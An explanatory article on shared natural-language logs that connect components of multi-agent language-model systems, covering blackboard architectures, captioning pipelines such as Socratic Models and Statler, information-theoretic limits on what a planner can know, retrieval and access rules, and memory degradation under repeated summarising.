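# Shared natural-language logs in multi-agent language-model systems: coordination and transparency

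## What a shared natural-language log is

A shared natural-language log is a running record in ordinary sentences that several AI models or programs write to and read from while they work on a common task. Designers use them to connect models that could not otherwise exchange information, such as one that processes images and one that processes only text. People can read the log too, so it may also show them some of what happens inside the system.

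Suppose that a household robot runs three models. A camera model turns images into descriptions, and a speech model turns sound into words. The third is a planner, a language model that handles only text and decides what the robot does. Nothing connects the three except one text file, which after half a minute holds four lines:

| Time | Writer | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02:05 | Camera model | A mug lies on its side on the kitchen table. Liquid is spreading toward the edge. |
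| 10:02:07 | Speech model | A man's voice asks for a cloth. |
| 10:02:09 | Planner | Fetch the cloth from the sink and wipe the table. |
| 10:02:31 | Camera model | No cloth at the sink. A cloth hangs on the oven door. |

The planner received no images or sound. It chose the sink from general knowledge of kitchens, and the fourth line contains the information it needs to send the robot to the oven instead. A person who opens the file can follow all of this. But suppose a laptop was also on the table, near the spill, and the camera model left it out. The planner could not have the laptop moved to safety, and a person reading the file could not tell that it was there.

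A *component* is any model, module or agent that writes to the log or reads from it. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing an action, such as a web search or a file edit, and receiving the result before it chooses again. An *entry* is one item in the log, together with any author, time and source stored with it. The *shared log* is the whole ordered collection of entries, which other writers call a history log, a memory pool or a message board. *Provenance* is the record of who wrote an entry, when, and from which inputs or earlier entries. The kitchen log has partial provenance because it gives a writer and a time but does not identify the image on which the first line is based. *Agent memory*, AAIF's guide to how AI agents store information, recommends more detailed records for a store that several agents use. Operators should be able to tell which user, agent, source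 or tool produced an item, and to reconstruct how it was written, changed and retrieved.

Ordinary language has drawbacks as a medium for a shared log. In *Interactive Natural Language Processing*, a survey of how language models exchange information with people, tools and one another, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) credit it with flexibility, simplicity and readability, but fault it for being ambiguous and hard for a program to parse. A fixed template such as "pick up [object]" reduces these problems. A formal language such as SQL or Python reduces them further, but it takes training to read, a small error can make a whole statement useless, and it conveys nuance badly. For example, a database could easily store "mug, table", but it could record liquid spreading toward the edge only if someone had thought to include a column for that in advance.

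### Direct messages and shared memory

The robot's designer could have had the camera model send its descriptions straight to the planner instead of using a file. The sender would then need an address for every recipient. STScI (2012), the institute that runs science operations for the Hubble Space Telescope, reported that the controlling process in one of its data pipelines needed a destination for every message, and that control of the entire system became ambiguous if a recipient failed. Keeping and recovering control reduced the pipeline's throughput as much as the volume of observations did. The institute was considering blackboard designs, an older form of shared workspace, because they might decouple the processes.

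With a shared memory, the sender leaves its message in a pool and the receiver fetches it from there. The camera model doesn't need the planner's address, and it can leave a message while the planner is busy or has crashed. Adding components is also easier. If four components must all be able to send to each other directly, the designer has to maintain twelve one-way links. A shared log requires only four connections, and a fifth component adds one more.

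Wang and colleagues divide shared memory by the form in which messages are stored. *Hard memory* is text that people can read, usually a history log. Their main example is Socratic Models, a 2022 system in which vision, audio and language models interact through such a log. *Soft memory* holds vectors, long lists of numbers that a model can query but people cannot read. The two differ in readability, and even a record made of discrete symbols can be unreadable, as when a model converts an image into a sequence of code numbers and passes those on. A shared natural-language log is hard memory by definition, but not all hard memory connects several models. The survey also counts as hard memory a system that stores users' feedback and uses it to edit later prompts to GPT-3.

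The survey lists advantages and drawbacks of both kinds of shared memory compared with direct communication. A component can retrieve earlier messages, and a memory can hold a large volume of information, but the contents can become noisy or outdated. In the kitchen, the line about the mug becomes false as soon as somebody picks the mug up, and nothing in the file marks the change. Retrieval also takes time and makes a component somewhat less predictable, because its behavior depends on which old messages it fetches. Wang and colleagues give no measurements for these points, and how much each one matters will differ from system to system.

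### The blackboard systems of the 1970s and 1980s

The idea is older than language models. Nii (1986), in *The Blackboard Model of Problem Solving and the Evolution of Blackboard Architectures*, traces it to Hearsay-II, a speech-understanding program developed between 1971 and 1976, which she counts as the first blackboard system. Hearsay-II answered spoken questions about a collection of computer-science abstracts, with a vocabulary of 1,011 words. Speech is ambiguous at every stage. A listener unsure whether one word was "till" or "tell" and whether another was "brings" or "rings" has four phrases to choose from. Evidence for the choice may come from the sound, the dictionary or the grammar.

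*The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System* (1980) describes how Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues combined these kinds of evidence. About a dozen independent programs, called knowledge sources, each covered one specialty. Each knowledge source had a condition, which specified when it could contribute, and an action, which made the contribution. All of them worked on a global database, the blackboard, where they posted hypotheses about the utterance. Each hypothesis had a label (a word, a syllable or a speech sound), a start and end time, and a credibility rating.

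For the question "Are any by Feigenbaum and Feldman?", the first program cut 2.25 seconds of sound into labelled segments. The new segments met the condition of a second program, which posted likely classes of syllable. These triggered a third, which looked the syllables up in a dictionary and posted candidate words, typically about fifty for each syllable position. Other programs joined words into sequences, parsed them, predicted which words might come before or after, and checked the predictions against the sound. These programs, called knowledge sources, never called one another directly. Instead, the partial results that one posted on the blackboard triggered others.

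This made far more actions possible than the computer could carry out, so a scheduler gave each waiting action a priority and ran the highest. It estimated how useful an action would be from the hypotheses that had triggered it, the changes it was likely to make, and the overall state of the blackboard. Erman and colleagues compared this with a version that ran every triggered program in no particular order. The scheduled version got 29 percent of words wrong, compared with 48 percent for the other, and took less than half the processing time. The gain depended on reliable ratings of the hypotheses. At the level of single words, a correct hypothesis ranked on average only between fourth and fifth against about twenty wrong competitors. Selective scheduling made results worse at that level, so the team went back to processing the lower levels one after another.

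Corkill's 1991 magazine article *Blackboard Systems* explains the design by describing human specialists seated in front of a large blackboard. Each watches for a chance to apply her expertise and adds to what is already there, and a manager decides whose turn it is. Two of Corkill's points also apply to language models. The specialists need a common language, because most of them can't use an entry written in jargon that only a few understand. A blackboard system also needs a control component, separate from the shared database, that chooses who acts next. By that standard the kitchen file is only a shared log, since no part of the robot decides whether the camera or the planner should go first. Designers have since used language models as the specialists, as Wei, Chen and colleagues (2026) did for programming contests in *ARIADNE*.

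Hearsay-II's blackboard differed from a natural-language log. Its entries were labels with ratings, and any knowledge source could modify an existing one, whereas a history log normally keeps old lines and adds new ones below. The blackboard also left out much of the work. Most knowledge sources kept their intermediate results in private data structures, and when Erman and colleagues tried to push that internal work through the blackboard, the attempts either failed or slowed the system intolerably. Corkill treats this privacy as a merit because each specialist can be a black box and still contribute, but it also meant that anyone reading the blackboard saw the specialists' conclusions and little of how they had reached them.

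HARPY, a rival system that compiled its knowledge of sounds, words and sentences into a single network, was faster and more accurate than Hearsay-II on the same test data. Erman and colleagues attributed part of the difference to HARPY's more thorough tuning, but they conceded that a blackboard's flexibility may no longer justify its overhead once a satisfactory problem-specific method exists.

### Four records that are easy to confuse

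A language model works from its *context window*, the limited amount of text it can take in at once. It keeps nothing of the task between calls, so the surrounding software must supply any text it needs again. An entry in a shared log can therefore affect a component's next step only if the software or the component itself brings that entry, or something derived from it, into the window. Long histories do not fit, so software often replaces the older part with a summary. AAIF points out that a summary may drop a detail or preserve a mistaken conclusion after the material behind it has gone.

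Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, in text called the *chain of thought*. This text usually stays private to the model that produced it, so the planner's deliberation about sinks and ovens would not appear in the kitchen file. People discussing AI oversight often refer to "logs" without specifying whether they mean the chain of thought, the shared log or one of two other records.

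| Record | Who or what writes it | What it would hold in the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Shared log | The components, for one another | The four lines in the file |
| Private chain of thought | One model, before it acts | The planner's reasons for trying the sink first |
| Transcript | The software that runs one agent | Everything the planner received, its reasoning, its commands to the robot and the results |
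| Activity log | The operating software, automatically | The times of model calls, motor commands and writes to the file |

A *transcript* records one agent's run, normally including its chain of thought and the parts of the shared log it read. Someone with only the planner's transcript would learn nothing about the camera model's work except what that model had posted. An *activity log* is a record that the software generates automatically as it runs, without a model writing any of it. It can show that the planner wrote to the file at 10:02:09, even if the planner later deletes the line, but it doesn't include the planner's reasons.

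The word "memory" is similarly ambiguous. According to AAIF, developers use it for conversation histories, instruction files, searchable document collections, saved workflow states and stores shared between agents. A saved workflow state, or checkpoint, lets an interrupted run resume where it stopped, while a shared store lets other agents or later runs use its contents. One product may offer both, but they usually need different rules for access and retention.

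### What a log is for, and what it tells an observer

Research on shared logs covers both coordination and transparency. Coordination is how components use the log to divide a task, pass on results and decide who acts next. Transparency is how much a person or an automated monitor can learn from the log about the inputs and internal states of the components that wrote it. A log may work well for coordination but provide little transparency, as in the kitchen example, where the entries in the file were enough to get a cloth to the table but never mentioned the laptop.

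How much an observer learns from a log depends on several properties. *Legibility* is how easily a person without special context can understand an entry. *Faithfulness* is how closely a model's written account of its reasons matches what determined its behaviour. For example, a planner might write "the sink is closest" when it was only repeating a common pattern from its training text. *Coverage* is the share of the relevant communication and activity that a record contains, and it falls when components communicate outside the record. *Monitorability* is how reliably a monitor that reads the record can detect a particular kind of behaviour, so it depends on both the record and the behaviour. A monitor might be able to tell from a log that a robot is ignoring requests, but not that it is misreporting what its camera sees.

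A few symbols make the two questions more exact. Let *x* stand for the input that a component receives from outside the log, such as an image, a sound or the result of a web search. Let *m* be the entry it writes, *L* the log, and *a* an action, such as moving an arm or running a program. If one component writes at each step *t*, then

*m*ₜ = *f*(*x*ₜ, *L*ₜ₋₁)

*L*ₜ = *L*ₜ₋₁ followed by *m*ₜ

where *f* stands for everything the component does to turn what it receives into text, including any private reasoning. An action has the same form, *a*ₜ = *g*(*x*ₜ, *L*ₜ₋₁), and for a planner with no senses of its own it reduces to *a*ₜ = *g*(*L*ₜ₋₁). This is the simplest case, in which each component reads the whole log and nobody edits it. Wei and colleagues use comparable notation for their programming system: the state at each step is a pair, the current draft of the program and the blackboard,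 and an action turns that pair into the next one.

Coordination then concerns how *a* depends on *L*. Transparency concerns what a reader can infer from *L* about *x* and about what happened inside *f* and *g*. This inference is often impossible. If two different inputs lead to the same *m* and the rest of the log is unchanged, no reader of *L* can tell which input occurred. For example, the first line of the log was the same whether or not the laptop was on the table.

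## How components turn their inputs into entries

Logs like the kitchen robot's, in which image and sound models write descriptions for a language model to read, originate with *Socratic Models* (Zeng, Attarian and colleagues, 2022), a framework from Google. It is based on the observation that models trained on different data acquire different knowledge. A model trained on captioned photographs can match words to pictures, while a language model has processed novels, spreadsheets and exam questions, but no images. The framework connects such models without further training by inserting the output of one into a written template for the next.

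### From an image to a written history

The main image model in these experiments was CLIP, which scores how well a piece of text matches an image. CLIP cannot generate text, so the system needs several steps to turn a video frame into a sentence. It first uses CLIP to score the names of 365 kinds of place against the frame and keeps the best few, then does the same with 600 kinds of object. GPT-3, a language model, takes these labels and proposes activities that would fit them. CLIP scores the proposed activities against the frame, and GPT-3 turns the remaining places, objects and activity into a first-person sentence. Given a porch, a package and a door, for example, GPT-3 can propose "receiving a package", an activity that most activity-recognition datasets lack.

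The software adds the time of the frame to each sentence and joins the sentences into a "language-based world-state history". One such history, from a wearable camera's video, includes getting dressed at 8:31 in the morning, making coffee at 10:17, receiving a package at 3:24 and eating a sandwich at 5:27. To answer a question about the day, the system puts the history and the question into one prompt, which GPT-3 completes. GPT-3 gave 10:17 as the time the wearer last drank coffee, although the entry for that time was only about making it.

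Zeng and colleagues illustrated this question answering with examples but did not score it. They measured performance on three narrower tasks. CIDEr, the metric in the first two rows below, measures how closely a caption matches human-written captions.

| Task | Socratic Models | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Captioning 100 photographs (CIDEr) | 44.5, or 76.3 with three example captions in the prompt | 18.0 for the best earlier system without training on the task; 152.4 for a system trained on it |
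| Captioning images that illustrate an article (CIDEr) | 38.9 | 11.3 for a system trained on the task |
| Ranking a correct caption first for a video | 44.7% of videos | 40.3% with images alone; 54.6% for a system trained on the task |

The video result is the clearest evidence that adding a component that writes text can help. The comparison system matched captions to videos with CLIP alone. Zeng and colleagues kept its image features and added a speech recogniser, whose transcript GPT-3 summarised in a sentence. On the 1,007 videos with enough speech to transcribe, the share with a correct caption ranked first rose from 41.5 to 54.9 percent. The photograph result shows that working without training lowers scores, although some of the gap arose because the system tended to write longer captions than the ones it was scored against.

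### What a caption drops, and what it adds

Each step in producing a caption loses detail. Zeng and colleagues report that their captions often missed shirt colour, facial expressions and the relative positions of objects. A planner cannot determine from a list of labels such as "mug, table, laptop" whether the laptop is beside the spill or at the far end of the table.

The software captions only some frames of a long video, because describing every frame would produce more text than the language model could take in. If it samples frames at regular intervals, it can miss something brief, such as a person adding salt to a pot. If it searches for frames that match the question, it can miss related events. For example, a search for "chopping wood" finds the chopping but not the campfire afterwards, which explains why the person needed the wood.

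The language model also tends to leave out details that seem out of place. For one frame, the places CLIP ranked highest were a nursing home, a landfill and a living room, and the objects were wine, a wine glass and a woman. From these, GPT-3 generated a summary saying that the wearer was probably enjoying a glass of wine with a friend or loved one. Omitting the landfill was probably right, but the companion's relationship to the wearer was a guess. Zeng and colleagues point out that the same tendency could remove a rare event that really happened, such as someone walking past in a purple unicorn costume.

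Some false detections remain in the history. CLIP wrongly detected a hamster on a staircase, and the history then stated that the wearer saw one there. When later asked whom the wearer had interacted with, the system answered a woman and a hamster. In a separate trial on the staircase frame, GPT-3 suggested sounds that might go with the scene, and an audio model picked footsteps as the best match. The new summary mentioned footsteps but no hamster. Zeng and colleagues still left sound out of their histories because the audio model was less reliable than CLIP across the range of noises in the video.

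A missing entry causes a different problem, because a language model may fill the gap. When asked whether the wearer had driven that day, the system said no and explained that the wearer had been at home all day. No entry mentioned a car or ruled one out, and the same history recorded the wearer at a campsite.

In *Multimodal Fusion with LLMs for Engagement Prediction in Natural Conversation*, Ma, Joo and colleagues (2024) measured one such gap. They recorded 19 pairs of strangers talking while wearing smart glasses, and turned each conversation into a transcript that included the words, each speaker's dominant facial expression, and the share of time the speaker looked at the other's face, to the nearest ten percent. GPT-4 then filled in a questionnaire as though it were one of the participants. The transcript did not record laughter, but GPT-4 tended to answer as if the pair had laughed.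 Its rating on the laughter item matched the participant's 10.3 percent of the time on average, which is worse than picking one of the seven possible ratings at random.

### Reporting results and keeping a current state

A robot's actions change its surroundings, so a description written before an action may be wrong afterward. Inner Monologue, a 2022 method for robot planning, therefore returns text to the planner during the task. This text includes reports of whether the last action worked (success detection), descriptions of the scene, and answers from people. The fourth line of the kitchen log, which reports no cloth at the sink, is this kind of feedback. Inner Monologue found that such feedback significantly improved how well robots completed high-level instructions, without additional training of the language model.

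Feedback makes the history longer, and the planner has to work out the present situation from it each time. *Statler* (Yoneda, Fang and colleagues, 2023) replaces the growing history with one description of the present. It prompts a language model in two roles. The *world-state reader* takes the description and an instruction and writes code for the robot. The *world-state writer* takes the same inputs and produces a new description, which overwrites the old one.

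Suppose the description lists a dirty cyan block and a clean yellow block, and the instruction is to put the cyan one on the yellow one. The reader writes one command to move the block and another to update the state. The writer then adds that the cyan block is on the yellow block. It also changes the yellow block from clean to dirty, because in this task a dirty block soils any clean block it touches. The robot's sensors cannot detect dirt, so the system tracks it only in this line of text.

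Yoneda and colleagues tested Statler on three simulated tasks, with 20 episodes per task. Each episode had 5 to 16 instructions and failed if any response was wrong. The baseline, Code-as-Policies, writes robot code from the past actions without keeping a state.

| Episodes completed | Moving blocks | Tracking dirt | Comparing weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code-as-Policies | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The same, with written reasoning at each step | 25% | 0% | 30% |
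| Statler | 50% | 40% | 55% |

The zeros overstate the difference, since Code-as-Policies handled between 54 and 84 percent of individual instructions correctly. It failed mainly on instructions that depended on earlier steps. Statler succeeded on 83, 65 and 55 percent of those instructions in the three tasks, compared with 31, 5 and 0 percent for Code-as-Policies. Yoneda and colleagues chose instructions that were hard for language models, and every episode contained at least one that required memory. On a real robot arm, Statler completed four of ten episodes and Code-as-Policies completed two, but ten episodes are too few to support a firm comparison.

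Statler's writer works from the old description and the instruction, so its entries state what should have happened. If the gripper dropped the cyan block on the floor, the writer could still record it as sitting on the yellow one. Success detection like Inner Monologue's could catch that error. The writer also labeled blocks as clean or dirty when nobody had said which they were, and it sometimes marked a lower block as dirty when the block on top of it was clean.

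In the kitchen example, a maintained state would keep the line about the mug from going out of date, because the line would change once somebody picked the mug up. But a reader of the new state could no longer find out when the mug fell. Overwriting also removes the evidence needed to trace a mistake, unless the software keeps the old versions.

### The log as a limit on what the planner can have known

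In all these systems a planner acts on text that another component produced. The loss this causes can be put in terms of *mutual information*, written *I*(*x*; *m*). It measures, in bits, how much uncertainty about *x* falls on average once *m* is available, and it is zero when the two are unrelated. As before, *x* is the camera's image, *m* the entry and *a* the planner's action. Suppose that the planner learns about the image only from the entry:

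*x* → *m* → *a*

The arrows mean that, once the entry is fixed, the action has no further connection with the image. The *data-processing inequality*, a standard result of information theory, then states that

*I*(*x*; *a*) ≤ *I*(*x*; *m*)

The proof takes two lines. The information that the entry and the action together give about the image can be split up in either order:

*I*(*x*; *m*, *a*) = *I*(*x*; *m*) + *I*(*x*; *a* | *m*)

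*I*(*x*; *m*, *a*) = *I*(*x*; *a*) + *I*(*x*; *m* | *a*)

The vertical bar means "given". The last term of the first line is zero, because the action adds nothing about the image once the entry is known. The last term of the second line cannot be negative, so *I*(*x*; *m*) is at least *I*(*x*; *a*). For a planner that reads several entries, the whole log *L* replaces *m*.

Suppose the mug is equally likely to be upright or spilled, and a laptop is equally likely to be on the table or not, independently of the mug. The image then contains two relevant bits. An entry that reports the mug's state and never mentions laptops passes on one bit, and the planner's action can reflect at most that one. The entry provides no information about the laptop, so the planner must be exactly as likely to try to move a laptop when there is one as when there isn't. The planner may have learned in training that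 people often leave laptops on tables, and it may check for them every time, but that knowledge is the same whether or not a laptop is there, so the limit still holds.

Improving the writer may matter more than improving the reader, because even a better reader cannot recover what the writer left out. *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design* (He, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) tested this on text documents. One language model (the writer) summarised a document for a given question, and a second (the reader) answered the question from the summary. On medical records, enlarging the writer from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters made the answers 1.6 times as accurate. Enlarging the reader from 70 to 405 billion parameters raised accuracy by no more than 12 percent.

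They also estimated the mutual information between documents and summaries by comparing how probable a summary is given its own document with how probable it is, on average, given every document in the set. A sentence such as "the patient has a medical history" is about equally probable given any of the documents, so it scores close to zero. Summaries from the larger model contained about five times as many bits of information about their documents per token (a word or part of a word) as those from the small one.

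However, mutual information does not measure whether an entry is true. A camera model that always called mugs bowls and bowls mugs would score as well as one that named them correctly, but it would mislead every planner that took its words literally. Of the failures that He and colleagues traced to the summary, about 36 percent involved a summary with a wrong answer, 33 percent a summary with no answer, and 30 percent a summary that left out details the answer needed.

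The limit holds only if the log is the planner's sole source of information about the image. Another source can easily be present, as in an experiment by Zeng and colleagues in which GPT-3 captioned images for an article using both labels from CLIP and the article's text. When they removed the labels, leaving no input derived from the image, the caption score rose slightly, from 38.9 to 40.1. They could not tell whether the article was related closely enough to the image to substitute for it or the material was in GPT-3's training data. For plain descriptions of what the image showed, removing the labels did lower the score, from 22.6 to 20.6.

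Private memory has the same effect. If the robot's owner told the planner that her laptop was on the kitchen table, and nobody logged the conversation, the planner might move the laptop even though the log never mentions it. Counting everything the planner received repairs the inequality, which becomes *I*(*x*; *a*) ≤ *I*(*x*; *L*, *s*), where *s* is all the other inputs and memories. Establishing what information the planner could have had therefore requires *s* as well as the log. In practice, that means the planner's full transcript and any memory it carried over from earlier runs.

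Developers have since made this exception much more common by training natively multimodal models, single models that take in images and text together, and in some cases sound. A planner of this type can check the camera image for a laptop when the question comes up. It doesn't depend on a captioner having mentioned one, and it isn't limited to a fixed list of 365 places and 600 objects. Zeng and colleagues had proposed passing images between modules as a later extension. Direct access to images improves the planner, but also lets it use information about the scene that isn't in the log.

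Written entries have also remained useful because many tasks involve more material than a model can handle well at once. A smaller model condenses the material into an entry for a larger one to read. He and colleagues describe this as a recurring pattern in products such as Deep Research, which searches and summarises sources, and Claude Code, a programming agent. The larger model could often have processed the original, but it receives only the summary.

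### Changing one line of the kitchen log

The kitchen log is short enough to see what each line contributes. It records a spill (line 1), a man's request for a cloth (line 2), the planner's decision to fetch the cloth from the sink and wipe the table (line 3), and the discovery that the cloth hangs on the oven door (line 4). The table below assumes the planner has no other input and follows the log sensibly.

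| Change to the log | What the planner does next |
|---|---|
| None | Takes the cloth from the oven door and wipes the table |
| Line 1 deleted before the planner writes line 3 | Looks for a cloth to give to the man, and leaves the spill |
| Line 1 deleted after line 4 | Takes the cloth from the oven door and wipes the table |
| Line 2 deleted | Takes the cloth from the oven door and wipes the table |
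| Line 4 deleted | Keeps looking for the cloth at the sink |
| "Oven door" changed to "chair" in line 4 | Goes to the chair and finds no cloth |
| "A laptop stands beside the mug" added to line 1 | Moves the laptop, then fetches the cloth |

The effect of deleting line 1 depends on when this happens. Once the planner has written "wipe the table", deleting line 1 changes nothing, because line 3 also contains part of what it conveyed. A test that deletes an entry to measure its importance should therefore rerun the system from the point where the entry appeared. Otherwise, an entry that started the whole sequence can look irrelevant. The request for a cloth has no effect in this table because the spill was reason enough to fetch one, but it would matter if the spill had gone unreported.

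A real language model can respond differently to the same log on different runs, so an experimenter would have to run each version many times and compare how often each action occurs. Some of the studies above made such comparisons on a larger scale. Statler without its state is Code-as-Policies, which completed no episodes. Ma and colleagues instead added entries to a transcript of the speech, and including where the speakers looked reduced GPT-4's typical error from 1.67 to 1.42 points on the seven-point scale.

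### What an entry should record

The lines in the kitchen log give a writer, a time and a sentence. A better version of the first would look like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Text | A mug lies on its side on the kitchen table. Liquid is spreading toward the edge. |
| Author | Camera model, version 3 |
| Time | Image taken 10:02:03, entry written 10:02:05 |
| Source | Ceiling camera, frame 3117 |
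| Confidence | Mug on its side, 0.97; liquid spreading, 0.70 |

The *author* field lets a reader give more weight to components that are usually right. In the experiments by Zeng and colleagues, a line based on the audio model's output deserved less trust than one based on CLIP's. If an operator finds a fault in one release of a model, recording the version also helps them identify the entries that release wrote.

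The *time* field lets a component answer questions about order and judge whether a line may be out of date. It is better to record both when the image was captured and when the entry was written, because a slow model can write a new entry about an old image. For example, if somebody set the mug upright at 10:02:04, the entry was already wrong when it appeared.

The *source* is what the entry is based on, which is not the same as its author. The speech model wrote that a man's voice asked for a cloth, but the voice could have been the owner's or a television's, and the planner should fetch a cloth only for the owner. Identifying speakers can be difficult, and Ma and colleagues labelled them by hand because automatic tools did poorly on their recordings. The source field should also distinguish observation from inference. In Statler, "The yellow block is dirty" is inferred from a rule about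 contact, and a reader who knows that can check the rule.

A *confidence* value would have shown that the hamster label was doubtful. CLIP's scores decided which labels went into the history, but the history listed the labels without their scores, so "hamster" looked as certain as "staircase". Hearsay-II, a speech-understanding program from the 1970s, attached a credibility rating to each hypothesis on its blackboard. Such numbers are useful only if somebody has checked them against results. He et al. found that models with one to three billion parameters could assign high probability to nonsensical text, so a model's own estimate of its reliability may be badly wrong.

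The camera model's entry can be correct and have high confidence throughout but still omit the laptop. The source is the only one of the four fields that helps a reader find what was omitted. If the system has kept frame 3117, a person or another model can find the laptop in that image.

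## How components choose what to read, and how errors spread

The kitchen robot's planner can read its entire log before every decision because the log has four lines. At four lines every half minute, the log would pass 11,000 lines in a day, and each component would have to rely on a selection of entries. The selection method affects which useful entries a component misses and how far a wrong entry spreads.

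### Recent entries and scored retrieval

The simplest method is to read the most recent entries, up to a fixed number. This takes little compute and requires no judgement about content, but it drops entries purely because of their age. If the camera model reported at breakfast that the oven door doesn't close properly, the planner would no longer read that entry at lunchtime, when someone turns the oven on.

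Scored retrieval searches the whole record and returns the entries with the highest scores. An influential version comes from *Generative Agents* (2023), a simulation in which language models played the residents of a small town. Each agent had its own private *memory stream*, a list of plain-language observations about what it did and what it saw others do. The full stream did not fit into the context window and could distract the model, so the software scored every memory and supplied only the best:

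score = *α*₁ · recency + *α*₂ · importance + *α*₃ · relevance

Recency falls exponentially with time. A language model rates importance from 1 to 10. To measure relevance, the software converts the memory and a description of the current situation into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and calculates how closely the two point in the same direction (their cosine similarity). It then rescales all three scores so that the lowest value in the stream becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. According to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), the released code set all three weights to 1, and most retrieval-based memories still use the scheme.

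Suppose the kitchen planner uses this score at noon to answer "Where is a clean cloth?" The recency value halves every hour, and the other values are invented.

| Entry | Recency | Importance | Similarity | Rescaled values | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, 10:00: Clean cloths are in the drawer under the sink. | 0.25 | 3 | 0.8 | 0 + 0.40 + 1 | 1.40 |
| B, 12:00: A van stands outside. | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 + 0 + 0 | 1.00 |
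| C, 11:00: The oven is on and its door is hot. | 0.5 | 6 | 0.3 | 0.33 + 1 + 0.17 | 1.50 |

For example, the rescaled recency of entry C is (0.5 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.33. If the prompt has room for only one entry, the planner receives the warning about the oven but not the location of the cloths. Doubling the weight on relevance would rank the entry about the cloths first, with a score of 2.40 against 1.67.

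Because of the rescaling, an entry's score also depends on what else is in the log. Suppose the log also contains "A pan caught fire" from the day before, with an importance of 10, a recency close to 0 and a similarity of 0.2. This unrelated entry widens the ranges of importance and recency, so A now scores 1.47, C scores only 1.22, and the planner finds the cloths.

In the simulated town, an agent's importance ratings affected only that agent, but a shared log has readers with different needs. A hot oven door matters a lot to a component that moves the robot's arm and hardly at all to the speech model, so a single importance rating can't suit both. Relevance adapts better because each reader supplies its own question.

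Scored retrieval can also miss an entry it should find. AAIF notes that similarity search may return something related without the exact information, and that file names, version numbers and error codes often need a keyword search as well. In *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026) report a similar problem in tests of MemClaw, their own commercial memory service. In 3 of 120 cases, an agent searched for half a minute without finding an entry from its own group. They attribute these failures to similar entries ranking above the one the agent needed.

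### Subscriptions and access rules

A subscription fixes in advance which kinds of entry a component receives. *MetaGPT* (2023) used subscriptions in a simulated software company whose staff were language models. According to *Towards Semantic-based Agent Communication Networks* (2026), a product manager breaks down the requirements, an architect produces a design, engineers write the code and a tester checks it. The agents publish structured documents to a common message pool instead of exchanging free-form chat, and each agent subscribes to the kinds of document its role requires. An engineer therefore receives the architect's design without reading everything the product manager has written.

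Subscriptions keep each agent's reading short, but they rely on the designer to predict what each role will need. If the kitchen planner subscribed to spills and spoken requests but not to lists of objects, an entry about a laptop on the table could go unread.

Access rules limit what a component can read, regardless of what it needs. Collaborative Memory, a 2025 design by Rezazadeh and colleagues, has private and shared tiers of memory. AAIF reports that the design's permissions are asymmetric and change over time, and that memory fragments are stored with their provenance. Two agents can therefore send the same query to the same store and receive different entries.

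Such rules have to cover every route to an entry. When Margalit and colleagues requested an entry by its identifier, MemClaw checked only which customer account it belonged to, so an agent could fetch an entry from a group it had no permission to read. The operator corrected this a day later, and in a repeat test the service refused all 36 such requests. The database company Neo4j's *Cross-agent memory sharing* warns developers that giving each conversation its own identifier organises the records but does not stop other programs with access to the database from reading them. AAIF also cites GateMem, a benchmark that tests usefulness, access control and forgetting together over 91 episodes with several participants. No method its creators tested did well on all three.

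An entry that a component needs and is allowed to read can still arrive too late. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) quotes a bug report about PraisonAI, a framework for building agents. The software added the user's message to the history only after one agent had started handing the task to another, so the receiving agent found no task.

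### Slack's security investigators

A system can also give its components summaries. Slack's *Managing context in long-run agentic applications* describes one in production use, in which teams of agents investigate security alerts. A Director decides what to ask, Experts on subjects such as cloud systems gather evidence, and a Critic checks the Experts' findings. One investigation can take hundreds of model requests and produce megabytes of output. Slack passes none of that message history from one agent call to the next. The agents rely on three documents instead:

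| Document | Writer | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Journal | Director | Short notes on decisions, observations, findings, questions, actions and hypotheses, which every agent receives |
| Review | Critic | The Experts' findings, each with a credibility score from 0 to 1 |
| Timeline | Critic | One chronological account, with up to three important gaps in the evidence |

Slack wanted agents to know enough about the wider investigation to avoid disconnected work, but not so much that they tended to confirm what the others already believed.

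The Critic can check the Experts' summaries by opening the tool calls they cite and reading the data they returned. Of 170,000 findings, it rated 63 percent as trustworthy or highly plausible and 26 percent as below the threshold for plausible. Only credible findings go into the Timeline, so the review kept a lot of weakly supported material out of later rounds. However, the scores are themselves a model's judgements. Slack uses a stronger model for the Critic and gives it a narrow task, but doesn't report how often its scores are right.

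Slack published edited extracts from an investigation of a false alert. A developer had installed a package, and the name of a script had triggered a detection rule. According to the Director's Journal, all four Experts agreed the alert was false, and the Timeline had a confidence of 0.83. The Timeline also lists a gap in the evidence. One analyst had used the wrong field name and searched the wrong path, which weakened the independent check, but this Journal line omits that. Slack considers the conclusion correct, but an agent that read only the Journal would have overestimated the evidence for it.

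### What repeated summarising loses

The Critic builds each new Timeline partly from the previous one. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that rewriting a summary many times can do more damage than writing it once. They used 19 ARC-AGI puzzles, in which the solver infers a rule from examples. GPT-5.4 could solve all 19 without any memory. They then had it write general lessons from the correct solutions and revise those lessons after each puzzle. After ten rounds, it solved only about 53 percent of the same puzzles. When each update covered the whole set of solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle after 50 rounds.

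Zhang and colleagues identify several causes. The model merged lessons from dissimilar problems and dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied. In the kitchen, "When there is no cloth at the sink, look on the oven door" might become "Cloths are on the oven door". Lessons from a run of similar problems also fitted those problems too closely.

Newer models showed the same pattern when they had full control of their own memory. Without memory, GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent on a larger set of puzzles. With memory, it reached 80 percent, then fell to 68 percent after 400 steps. Claude Sonnet 5 fell from a peak of 58 percent to 48 percent, still above the 40 percent it scored without memory. These experiments tested lessons that one agent keeps for later tasks, so a shared log of facts about a kitchen might degrade more slowly or in other ways.

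Full records of earlier attempts were generally about as useful as the lessons, and on simulated shopping tasks they remained useful while the lessons deteriorated. This suggests keeping the original entries when a system summarises them. RAPTOR, one of the methods covered in *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026), arranges summaries in a tree above the intact text, and a search can return material from any level. However, the store keeps growing, and a component that reads only the top level does not benefit from the original text.

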